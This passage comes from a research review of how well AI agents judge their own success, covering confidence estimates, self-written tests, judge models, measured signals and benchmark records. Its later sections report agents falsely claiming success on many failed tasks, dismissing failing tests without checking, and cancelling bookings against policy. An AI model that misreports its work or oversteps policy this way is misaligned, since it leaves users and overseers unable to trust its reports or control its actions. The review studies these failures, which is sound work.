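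Calibration and discrimination vary separately in other agents too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after finishing a task, when they could see the full history of the run. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both benchmarks. Their discrimination was better on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, but not on GAIA, a set of research questions.

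Some measured overconfidence may come from faulty grading, since an agent that solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration on τ-bench when they kept only tasks with verified answers. But grading errors could fully explain GPT's overconfidence in the coding study only if more than half of its recorded failures were actually successes.

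For retrying, discrimination matters more than calibration, because an operator can make up for poor calibration by moving the acceptance threshold. When the ROC curve follows the diagonal, the area under it (AUROC) is 0.5 and *t* equals *f* at every threshold, so retrying does not change the success rate.

An AUROC of 0.58 is only a little better than chance, which is 0.5. A yes-or-no check would have that score if it accepted 58% of successes (*t* = 0.58) and 42% of failures (*f* = 0.42). If every task were equally hard, retrying until such a check accepts would raise a 35% success rate to about 43%. By the same calculation, Claude would go from 27% to 31% and Gemini from 22% to 23%. A very strict threshold can sometimes do better than the AUROC suggests, but it could hardly help Gemini, because nearly all its estimates were close to 100% and it had succeeded in only about a fifth of those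 cases.

Even these small gains may be overstated. Each model made one patch per task, so the AUROC compares successes on some tasks with failures on others, and an agent can score well just by recognising easy tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooled scores mix foresight with differences in task difficulty. To know when to retry, an agent must distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An estimate made before the work cannot do this, however high its AUROC, because it is about the task rather than a particular attempt. It could help an agent decide which tasks to take on.

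### Telling the agent to find bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs counteracted its tendency to look for reasons to approve. In one task, a patch that failed had added an identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this reasonable and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further, saw that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

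Across the three models, the share of failed patches with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. If the agent accepts every patch rated 70% or higher, that share is *f*. The study does not report the corresponding values of *t*, so the fall in *f* does not by itself show that retrying would work better. An agent that lowered its estimates equally for good and bad patches would also have a lower *f*.

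GPT's estimates fell by 11 percentage points on successful patches and by 12 on failed ones. An operator could have achieved nearly the same effect by raising the threshold. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The instruction seems to have helped these two models find real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant on its own. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

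### Agents that can run their code

In the coding study, Kaddour and colleagues let the reviewers read the code but not run it, to keep them from seeing test results. This is the study's main limit, because a working coding agent can usually run its program, and some faults that are hard to spot by reading show up immediately when the program crashes. The low AUROC therefore describes judgment by reading, and a working agent could be much better at checking its own work.

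Running their code often doesn't seem to be enough for agents to tell whether they have failed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gave ten current agents 73 tasks, each of which involved building a software feature in successive stages. The agents could write and run tests but received no outside report of success. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Hidden tests confirmed the new behaviour in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages. If a passing last test counts as acceptance, the agents accepted about 77% of the stages that succeeded (*t*) and about 70% of those that failed (*f*), a ratio of 1.1.

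Failing tests did not help much either. Agents ended 367 stages on a failing test, and in 321 of them they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or as having existed before they started. They checked that claim in only 23 of those stages, by running the same test on the code they had started from. After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detecting the error was a larger obstacle than repairing it.

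Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but still failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the first expectation the code violated was written explicitly in the instructions, so those failures did not depend on unstated requirements. The agent's own tests can miss such errors because a test can cover the right behaviour but expect the wrong result.

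This shared misunderstanding, which makes *f* high, also appears in other fields. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering simulations that agents had tested but that failed a benchmark's checks. In 28.5% of them, the program and the calculation used to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or error.

Two studies of ordinary code repairs found passing tests somewhat more informative. In *EGSS* (2026), agents tested their own patch in 440 of 500 runs, and 35.7% of those runs still failed. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the point where a test run by the agent first passed. The patch was correct in 60% of cases where the agent had run only its own script, and in 72% of cases where it had run the test file that also held the hidden tests. These percentages show how much to trust an acceptance, but they do not give *f*,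 which also depends on how many bad patches the tests rejected.

### A household robot looks back

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in simulated homes. Eight models controlled an agent through 100 tasks, such as finding and eating some bread and then lying down. The agent received a camera image and a written description of its own state and the visible objects. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once without giving an error message, for example by making the agent drop something it was holding.

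Before starting, the agent listed which of the task's requirements it expected to meet. At the end, it listed which ones it had met, using its final view and the full history of its actions. A list counted as correct only if it exactly matched the requirements the agent actually met. All eight models were more accurate after the work than before it. However, the later lists still overstated how much the agent had completed, and on average the models were more confident than their accuracy justified.

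The errors often began during the work. In the later part of a run, the models overestimated their current progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one case, the simulator made the agent drop its bread. The model took the empty hand as a sign that the agent had eaten, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed. Mistakes like this also distorted the models' forecasts of the final result, since they became more confident of finishing after reports of progress, true or false.

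*EmbodiedMonitor* reports AUROC values from 0.69 to 0.86 after the work, but these are not comparable to the 0.51 to 0.58 for coding because they measure whether a model was more confident in its correct judgments than in its incorrect ones. A model that confidently and correctly reports a failure raises this score, whereas in the coding study a failed attempt should receive a low estimate. Seeing the outcome did not help every model on the household measure, where the AUROC was higher after the work than before it for five models and lower for three.

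The two studies may therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. *EmbodiedMonitor* counts correct judgments, and a model can get more of them right by becoming less optimistic about everything. The coding study also reports the mean squared error of the models' estimates, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Gemini's error fell from 0.77 to 0.65 after it saw the patch, even though its AUROC did not improve. The errors of GPT and Claude rose slightly.

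The difference is probably due mostly to what each agent could see. A household agent can often look at the result it needs to judge, such as whether the television is on or the cup is on the table, while the coding reviewer could not run the tests that determine whether a patch succeeds. Household agents' forecasts of near-complete success were also easy to improve on, because the agents could not foresee the simulator's interference. The coding reviewer could already study the existing code and judge how hard the task was.

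The household agent also remembered its own work, whereas the coding reviewer saw only a finished patch. This difference probably explains little by itself, because the agents that followed the coding work in progress could see its history, and that did not improve AUROC for GPT or Claude. The household models were also newer, and neither study can separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

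A model whose self-reports are weak may still hold better information about whether it succeeded. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained predictors on the internal activity of three small models as they worked on command-line, database and programming tasks. The predictors were better at predicting success than signals from the models' visible output. An operator with access to a model's internals may therefore be able to build a better check than the agent's stated confidence.

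### When there is nothing to find

In data analysis, an agent may never see anything that shows its conclusion is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no research questions about 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 (a firm "no") to 100 (a firm "yes"). They ran it 100 times on each dataset with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as extra irrelevant columns. They then ran it another 100 times after shuffling every column, which destroys any real relationship in the data.

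A second agent read each analysis and its code, then estimated how many of 100 reasonable repetitions would give a more positive answer. On the original data, the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual share of more positive runs was 0.34, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. On the shuffled data, where any positive answer was false, the correlation was 0.18, so the estimates were almost uninformative.

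This measures whether an agent knows how stable its conclusion is, though a stable conclusion can still be wrong. The measurement matters for retrying because an agent that cannot recognise a lucky result has no reason to run the analysis again. At least one run gave a positive answer on each of the 11 datasets, but for six of them the full set of runs did not support that answer.

When the agent reported an effect in shuffled data, it had sometimes misunderstood statistical significance, and at other times had tried several statistical tests and relied on the most favourable result. The second mistake is a form of retrying with a fallible check. A test at the usual 5% level accepts a non-existent effect one time in twenty, so an agent that runs up to ten independent tests and stops at the first success will find a false effect about 40% of the time.

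## Whether an outside success signal makes the difference

If agents gain little from retrying because they can't tell good attempts from bad ones, they should do better with an outside success signal. Comparing tasks with and without such a signal is a weak test, because the tasks also differ in other ways. A stronger test keeps the agent and the task the same and varies only the check that accepts or rejects the work. Park and Choi (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*

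### Three checks on the same agent

The agent had to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the steps of the signup process and the marketing text. In each run it proposed six changes, one after another. If a change passed the check, it went live and the agent built on it. If it failed, the software restored the last accepted version and gave the agent the reason.

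Signups came from simulated visitors. The simulator used a formula to calculate the chance of signing up from four properties of the site: whether the landing page had a clear button inviting people to act, the size of the page, the number of steps in the process, and the length of the text. It then counted signups in a fixed group of simulated visitors. The group's random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so luck could not make a better page look worse. Park and Choi kept the simulator on a separate network and confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach it.

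They compared three checks:

- the agent's own claim, which let through any change that the agent made and gave a reason for;
- a judge, which was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts;
- the simulator's count, which let a change through only if signups rose.

The judge had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and be wary of decoration that makes a page heavier. It had all the information except the signup figures.

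Each check controlled three runs, for a total of 54 proposed changes. The site started with about 33 signups. The agent claimed that every change was an improvement, but 56% of them did not increase signups.

| Check | Improvements accepted | Other changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that did not help | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
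| Stronger model as judge | 62.5% | 40% | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 100% | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Every run ended well above its starting point because the original site had large faults that the agent began to fix with its first change. The checks made a difference after that. Signups fell in all three runs that relied on the agent's own claims of success, dropping 19% from their peak, from an average of 95 to 76.7. One of those runs went as follows.

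| Change | Effect on signups | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting site | | 33 |
| Removed two steps before signup | +14 | 47 |
| Rewrote the headline and added a clear button | +48 | 95 |
| Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| Added text about other customers above the button | −6 | 98 |
| Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| Added a testimonial from a named customer | −6 | 91 |

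The agent's claims were right for the first three changes and wrong for the last three. It had used up the large improvements and moved on to standard marketing advice, which did harm on this site. The per-attempt success rate, *p*, therefore fell during the run, but *p* is constant in the retry formula. Stopping after three changes would have kept all 104 signups, but nothing in the agent's own record showed that it should stop then.

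### What the judge added

The judge rejected many harmful changes, but also good ones. Its rates can be used in the retry formula if each proposed change counts as an attempt. In the runs it controlled, 8 of the 18 changes raised signups, so *p* was 0.44. The judge accepted 5 of those 8 (*t* = 0.625) and 4 of the other 10 (*f* = 0.4). That makes *t*/*f* about 1.6, which moves the odds that an accepted change is good from 8:10 to 5:4. The formula gives an error rate of 4 in 9 among accepted changes, which is the 44% in the table.

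This agreement does not test the formula, because the rates and the result come from the same 18 changes. The judge did only slightly better than accepting every change, since its acceptances were right 56% of the time, compared with 44%. The difference could be luck, because accepting nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time.

Mistakes also build up in this kind of loop, because the agent kept going after it accepted an attempt, and each later acceptance could undo earlier gains. An agent that stops at the first accepted attempt can wrongly accept only one.

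The judge's reasons were sensible by ordinary marketing standards. It accepted a styled banner listing benefits, which reduced signups by 23 because it made the page heavier, and a short text about other customers, which reduced them by 10. It rejected two rewrites because it judged that they had broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 signups. It could measure page size and text length, but it had no information about how strongly each affected the simulated visitors.

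One of the judge's "mistakes" was arguably correct. It rejected removing a verification step because that would only bring in unverified signups, while the simulator counted the change as a gain of 7. If that rejection counts as correct, the share of improvements the judge wrongly rejected falls from 37.5% to 29%, although the 44% error among accepted changes stays the same. The simulator gives the true number of signups, but a site owner who wants real customers would need a different measure.

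### A task with visible requirements

Park and Choi repeated the experiment on a task where anyone could tell from the page whether the site succeeded. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. All three checks had this list of five requirements, and the measured check now counted how many the site met.

On this task, the judge accepted every change that met a further requirement and rejected every change that did not. Relying on the agent's own claim still meant accepting every change, including the half that achieved nothing. These mistakes did less harm than those on the signup task because most were small edits, such as rewording, that didn't change how many requirements were met.

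The same model judged both tasks, so general carelessness does not explain its errors on the signup task. However, the second task gave it a complete definition of success, while the signup task required it to guess what visitors respond to. A judge given the simulator's formula could presumably have worked out the right verdicts from the page alone. A check's reliability therefore depends on whether it has the information that determines success. For goals that depend on how people will behave, measurement is often the only way to get that information.

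The agent's failure on the visible task is harder to interpret. It had been asked to make improvements, so when it called each change an improvement, it may have been stating its aim more than judging the result. A separate review might have done better, as the bug-finding reviewers did for two of the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study. The experiment shows that an agent's routine claim of progress is useless as a check, but it gives less evidence of what the agent could do if it examined its own work.

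The measured check may have helped both by keeping harmful changes off the site and by giving the agent the exact signup figures. To separate these effects, Park and Choi ran the signup task three more times and told the agent only whether each change had passed the check. Final signups averaged 110, compared with 113 when the agent saw the figures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad changes rather than from helping the agent think of better ones.

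### How far the pilot can be trusted

The paper is a preliminary draft that reports a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per check. Runs under the measured check ended with between 92 and 130 signups, so a few more runs could noticeably change the averages. That check's error rate of zero was guaranteed because its rule accepts only increases, and for the same reason its runs could not end below their peak.

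Park and Choi also changed the definition of their main outcome. Their draft plan counted an accepted change as an error only if signups stayed exactly the same. Under that definition, all three checks had an error rate of zero on the signup task, because every change the first two wrongly accepted made signups fall. The new definition also counts falls, which makes more sense, and the paper gives results under both. But Park and Choi had not completed the procedure for freezing their plan before taking the measurements, and they call the work exploratory.

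The size of the effect depends on the simulator's formula. If the formula had rewarded testimonials, some of the agent's later changes would have helped, and its claims of success would have looked more reliable. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly, citing reports that about two thirds of the ideas experts find plausible don't help when companies test them on users. Real signups are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a rule that accepts every measured increase would sometimes be wrong too.

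The idea for the experiment came from a consumer website where an agent had judged its own work for about six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated because each had produced some new analysis, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After an outside program began judging the work by those figures, the agent switched from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is a single case without a comparison, and the outside program changed the goal as well as the judge.

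### Tests that agents write and tests that they receive

Coding studies offer larger samples. Several of them vary the agent's self-check and find that it makes little difference.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave coding agents 200 real software faults to repair, with and without the ability to run code. The two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, together repaired 69.75% of the faults when they could run the project's code freely, and 68.5% when the researchers told them not to run it and left out the software it needed. The difference is not statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite the instruction, so the researchers also blocked its test commands on half of the faults. It then repaired 63% of them, compared with 67% without restrictions.

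The agents' own tests often failed to reveal that a repair was wrong. For 81% of the faults that Claude Code could not repair under either condition, and for all of those that Codex could not, at least one of the agent's test runs still passed after it had edited the code. A test run can pass during the work without the agent accepting the final repair, so these figures are not exact values of *f*, but they are consistent with a check that accepts most failures.

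Asking for more tests doesn't seem to help either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model, but no model's number of solved tasks changed by more than 13 out of 500. With the original instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Many of the agents' test files served more to explore than to check, with more statements that print a value than statements that test whether it is right.

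Neither experiment shows what would happen with better tests. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the benchmark's own tests for the behaviour they had to produce. Across several models and three benchmarks, this raised the share of bugs fixed from 23.2% to 67.3%, and the share of new features built correctly from 13.3% to 59.5%. The agents also needed only about five test runs per task instead of eleven or twelve. The researchers inspected 50 of the repairs by hand, had a model examine the rest, and found none that merely gamed the tests.

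This effect is far larger than that of any change to the agents' own testing, but it may not come mainly from a better success signal. Tests also specify exactly what the software should do, while bug descriptions are often vague. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests' contents with a plain-language summary of the requirements, without code or pass conditions, the gain shrank by only 4%. They conclude that the tests helped mostly by making the task clear.

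Clear requirements can still improve a self-check. An agent that misunderstands its task tests its work against the wrong criteria and accepts the result. If it knows what the user wants, it is more likely both to do the right work and to notice when it has not. Clear requirements therefore raise *p* and lower *f* at the same time, and the experiment cannot show how much each change contributes.

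The agents' own tests fell well short of the benchmark's. Only 20.5% fully reproduced the problem the agent was meant to fix. Another 55.5% missed some cases, 12.5% did not reproduce the problem at all, and in 11.5% of cases the agent could not work out how to run the software. But when GPT-5 wrote tests for GPT-4o, or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them for GPT-5, the weaker model solved 19 to 28 percentage points more tasks. When the weaker model wrote its own tests in a separate stage, it gained at most 4 points.

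A stronger model therefore helped much more here than in the signup experiment. One likely reason is that the stronger coding agent could study the software and use what it learned to write tests that run on the real program, whereas the judge of the signup page could only form an opinion about how visitors would react.

Tests that protect existing behaviour help less than tests of the new behaviour. In Li and colleagues' bug fixes, tests of existing behaviour raised success from 23.2% to 29.2%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found an effect of similar size with newer models. Its agents handled a series of requests on the same software, with the tests from earlier requests either visible or hidden. Seeing those tests improved the results of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. Part of that gain came from names and conventions in the tests rather than from better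 checking. The tests for the current request were always hidden, so the agents still had no complete signal for their current work.

Training can make generated tests somewhat more useful. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one model wrote tests and another used the results to revise its repairs. Revision raised the share of faults repaired from 67.6% to 70.9% when the repairing model had trained on feedback from generated tests, and from 68.3% to 72.6% when it had trained on feedback from the benchmark's tests. Both versions relied on generated tests during evaluation, so training with a reliable signal may make a model slightly better at using an unreliable one later.

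Agents can also look for better evidence themselves. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), an agent writes programs that make a simulated flying robot handle objects. It completed 31.7% of the tasks with what the paper calls terminal feedback and 48.3% with a trace of how its program had run. In a third version, the agent wrote another program after each attempt to find out what had gone wrong, either by moving the robot to a better viewpoint or by having it touch and push things. Success rose to 75%, and the agent also became better at judging whether it had finished. The extra evidence helped explain failures as well as reveal them, so better stopping decisions account for only part of the gain.

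### Whether agents do best where success is cheap to check

These experiments bear on a broader claim by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which argued in 2026 that AI agents are far stronger on software tasks where success can be checked easily and with few resources, provided the tasks need few new ideas. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's standard set. The author had earlier expected a factor of about four.

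The proposed explanation resembles the logic of retrying. An agent can write a set of tests and use them to check its work over a very long time. The tests expose many of its poor decisions, so it can correct them before they do lasting damage. Several agents can write separate tests to reduce the risk that one misunderstanding spoils the whole project. If an agent notices and repairs nearly all its mistakes, the length of the task matters much less.

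Redwood Research based this partly on its own trials, in which agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on large software projects. The agents still tended to treat the work as finished too early, and the author had to remind them of their targets and push them to continue. A check that was easy to run was therefore not enough to make the agents stop at the right time, but the surrounding software and a few human reminders could compensate.

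In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The models may have seen the original programs during training, but they also rebuilt several for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation.

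Developers can train models on tasks whose results a program can grade, so agents may do well on these tasks because of practice rather than because they can check their work during the task. Results like these therefore do not show that easy checking is the cause. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. METR has offered both training and checking as explanations for the strong results on MirrorCode. A separate advantage is that large software projects are easy to divide among many agents that each need to know little about the whole.

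Redwood Research thinks both effects matter, but that checking during the work matters more. It expects a large gap between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only the developer can check during training, and a much smaller gap between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

An analyst looked for such patterns in METR's time-horizon tasks and mostly did not find them. The analyst placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment and had it score about 25 properties, most of them as present or absent. Several concerned checking, such as whether the agent could, with little effort, learn its exact score, find a good substitute for it, or tell whether its solution would pass. Others included how similar the task was to common training tasks and whether it needed new ideas.

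Longer tasks are harder for AI agents on average, so the analyst first adjusted for length. The analyst compared each model's success rate on a task with the rate its time-horizon curve predicts for tasks that take a human expert that long. A task counted as unusually hard if models did worse than predicted. The analyst averaged the results over four models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

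Before running the full analysis, the analyst named three properties as the most promising. Their effects were small, and one was in the opposite direction from what was expected. In the wider set, only one property, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the analysis does not rule out a real link between easy checking and success.

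The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the data might not show this. METR's tasks are all software tasks that a program can grade, so they leave out the work where success is hardest to judge. GPT-5.4's scores may also be unreliable, since the analyst checked only some of them and a yes-or-no score loses detail. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people are imprecise. Cheating could also obscure the difference, because a run with cheating scores zero even if the agent could have solved the task honestly.

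From reading transcripts, the analyst suspects that the most important factors in this set are how closely a task resembles the model's training and whether the agent can improve its solution in small steps. Working in small steps requires both a way to measure progress and a task without dead ends. If so, a quick check would help mainly on tasks where the agent can act on the result.

The narrow choice of tasks only partly explains why the link is missing. A program can grade every task in the set, but the agent does not always see the grade, and the analysis scored whether it does. The set should therefore contain both tasks that agents can check and tasks that only the grader can check, which is where Redwood Research expects the largest gap. But a task that a program can grade usually has a precise specification, which an agent can often use to write a reasonable test of its own. So even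 the tasks with a hidden grade may be fairly easy to check compared with most human work.

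## Recorded runs in which the claim contradicts the end state

Customer-service benchmarks put agents to work for a simulated company and record its database, so researchers can compare what an agent told the customer with what it did. Advani compared the two in 9,876 recorded runs by agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When these agents failed an airline or retail task, they reported success nearly half the time.

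The runs come from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of tasks that Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). In each task, a second language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund or a different flight. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change the company's records. If a request breaks the policy, the agent should refuse it and leave the records alone. After the run, a program checks whether the final state is the one the task requires.

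Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" or a refund with an amount counted as a claim of success. "I cannot", "shall I proceed" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission that the work was unfinished. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Human labels agreed with it on 91.5% of 200 unambiguous cases.

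Labels based on wording can be wrong, so Advani also used AppWorld, where an agent ends its run by recording a status of "success" or "fail" in a database field. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and Amazon, with 750 tasks and handwritten checks of the final database. The recorded runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old. Advani left out two agent designs that never sent "fail", and all runs without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had reported success.

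In tau2-bench, false success made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. The AppWorld figure of 75.8% is higher partly because it excludes ambiguous runs. Excluding them from tau2-bench too would raise the airline figure to 54% and the retail figure to about 63%. The AppWorld figure also excludes 1,042 runs from the two designs that had no status. If all of those runs failed, counting them would lower the figure to 49%.

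On tau2-bench, the share of failures that models falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its chain of thought, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These figures pool the three domains, so a model that failed mostly on telecom tasks would appear to report false success less often than one that failed mostly on airline tasks.

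### Mostly true claims, many hidden failures

A supervisor who reads an agent's reports needs to know what share of its success claims are true. Advani's run counts give an estimate if we assume that the agents reported every real success. The airline agents succeeded in 1,404 runs and falsely reported success in about 177, so about 89% of their roughly 1,581 success claims were true. The telecom agents succeeded in 3,608 runs and falsely reported success in 15, so 99.6% of their claims were true. The AppWorld counts don't require this assumption because the agents' status reports are on record. Those agents reported success 2,014 times and were right 589 times, or 29% of the time.

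| Tasks | Runs that succeeded | Failures reported as success | Success claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | 99.6% |
| AppWorld, runs with a status | 24% | 76% | 29% |

The assumption slightly favors the airline agents, because some of their successes were correct refusals, after which an agent may not claim to have done anything. If a quarter of the successes were refusals without such a claim, 86% of the remaining claims would be true.

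The airline agents usually succeeded, so most of their success reports were true even though they reported nearly half of their failures as successes. If they had succeeded in only 10% of runs and misreported failures at the same 45% rate, only about 20% of their success reports would have been true. A supervisor who learns to trust an agent on easy tasks could be badly misled when it moves on to hard ones.

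For retries, the important number is *f*, the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. In 100 airline runs, about 78 succeed, 10 fail with a claim of success, and 12 fail with an admission or an unclear message. Only those 12 can prompt another attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, the retry formula would cap the success rate at 89%, the same as the share of success claims that are true.

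Agents built on newer models show a similar pattern when they control simulated robot arms. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or inserting a graphics card. About 74% of Claude Code's completion claims and 78% of Codex's were true. Yet Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 71%.

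### What the database check gets wrong

A run in Advani's data can count as a false success even if what the agent says about the database is true. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a customer who asks an airline agent to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow it to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. If the agent then says "your reservation has been cancelled", the statement is true, but the run fails and the phrase search counts a false success. Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on the same benchmark and found such forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs without added safeguards, compared with 0.8% of retail runs. The agent would have to reread the policy to find this kind of mistake, because looking up the booking would not reveal it.

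The benchmark can also fail an agent that did the right thing. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, audited the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench and found errors that they say carried over into tau2-bench. One answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another task told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file, and the grader accepted only one. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrected tasks in all three domains in a later version, *τ³-Bench*.

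These errors could account for a good part of the false successes. In Im's study, two people labelled 120 runs without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. Extended to all 2,160 runs, their labels imply that the benchmark wrongly failed about 11% of runs, or roughly a quarter of those it failed. If the same share of Advani's airline failures were wrong, and all of those runs ended in claims of success, false success would fall from 45% of failures to about 27%. Advani's agents were stronger than Im's, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

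In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a judge built on GPT-5 to examine runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. The judge found that in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the model and domain, the agent broke a rule or served the customer badly, for instance by misstating the policy or inventing a price. GPT-5, the best agent of the three models, sometimes promised an action the customer had agreed to and then never took it. The researchers read all 131 of the airline cases and confirmed about 94% of the judge's findings.

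### Customers who can check the result

In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer has a problem such as a phone with no mobile data. The customer has 30 tools, half for changing the phone and half for reading its state. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode itself, so it asks the customer to do it, and the customer can then report whether the data works. If the phone is still broken, the customer can object before the agent closes the case. This outside feedback may be why the agent was honest about 79% of its telecom failures.

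The difference between 3% and 45% is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Telecom is the only domain where customers have tools, and it differs from the other two in several ways:

- A program assembled the telecom tasks from known faults, and the grading checks only whether the service works, while many airline tasks depend on whether the policy allows a request.
- The simulated customer made mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 6% of telecom conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed, compared with 13% in airline and 12% in retail.
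- Technical support may end in different words, such as "your data should be working now", which the phrase search would miss.

Advani found only 15 false successes in telecom across eight models, too few to show, for example, whether they happened mainly when the customer had not checked the phone. Advani therefore presents the customer's role as a hypothesis.

Barres and colleagues' benchmark offers a better test because they also ran the telecom tasks without a customer, giving the agent all the tools. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, but they did not compare the agents' closing claims. If agents falsely claimed success much more often on the same tasks without the customer, that would be good evidence that the customer's objections prevent such claims.

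### What agents do before they admit failure

In AppWorld's records, honest failures and false successes differ before the final report. Agents that honestly reported failure had often attempted the same change several times, such as sending two or three orders to the simulated Amazon shop. Some sent their final status and then started again by reading the user's profile. Agents that falsely reported success more often made a long series of lookups, such as repeated requests for a list of payments, and then reported success directly afterward. A classifier given only the sequence of calls distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen tasks.

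One explanation is that an attempted change is more likely than a lookup to produce a visible error. If the shop rejects an order, the agent learns that something is wrong and can try again, but a lookup can succeed and still leave the task undone. The differences between apps fit this explanation. False success made up 65% of failures with Amazon, where tasks usually require an order or payment, and more than 90% with Spotify and the notes app, where tasks involve more reading.

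All of these runs failed despite repeated attempts. All 454 runs that the agents reported as failed had failed, so the agents' only reporting errors were false claims of success. They made these claims in a larger share of failed runs on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many of them probably stopped too soon.

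### Handing the check to a second model

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's transcript and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. None separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even when instructed to check specific criteria or work through the conversation turn by turn. Giving the judges the benchmark's own description of the task, including the expected actions, did not help either.

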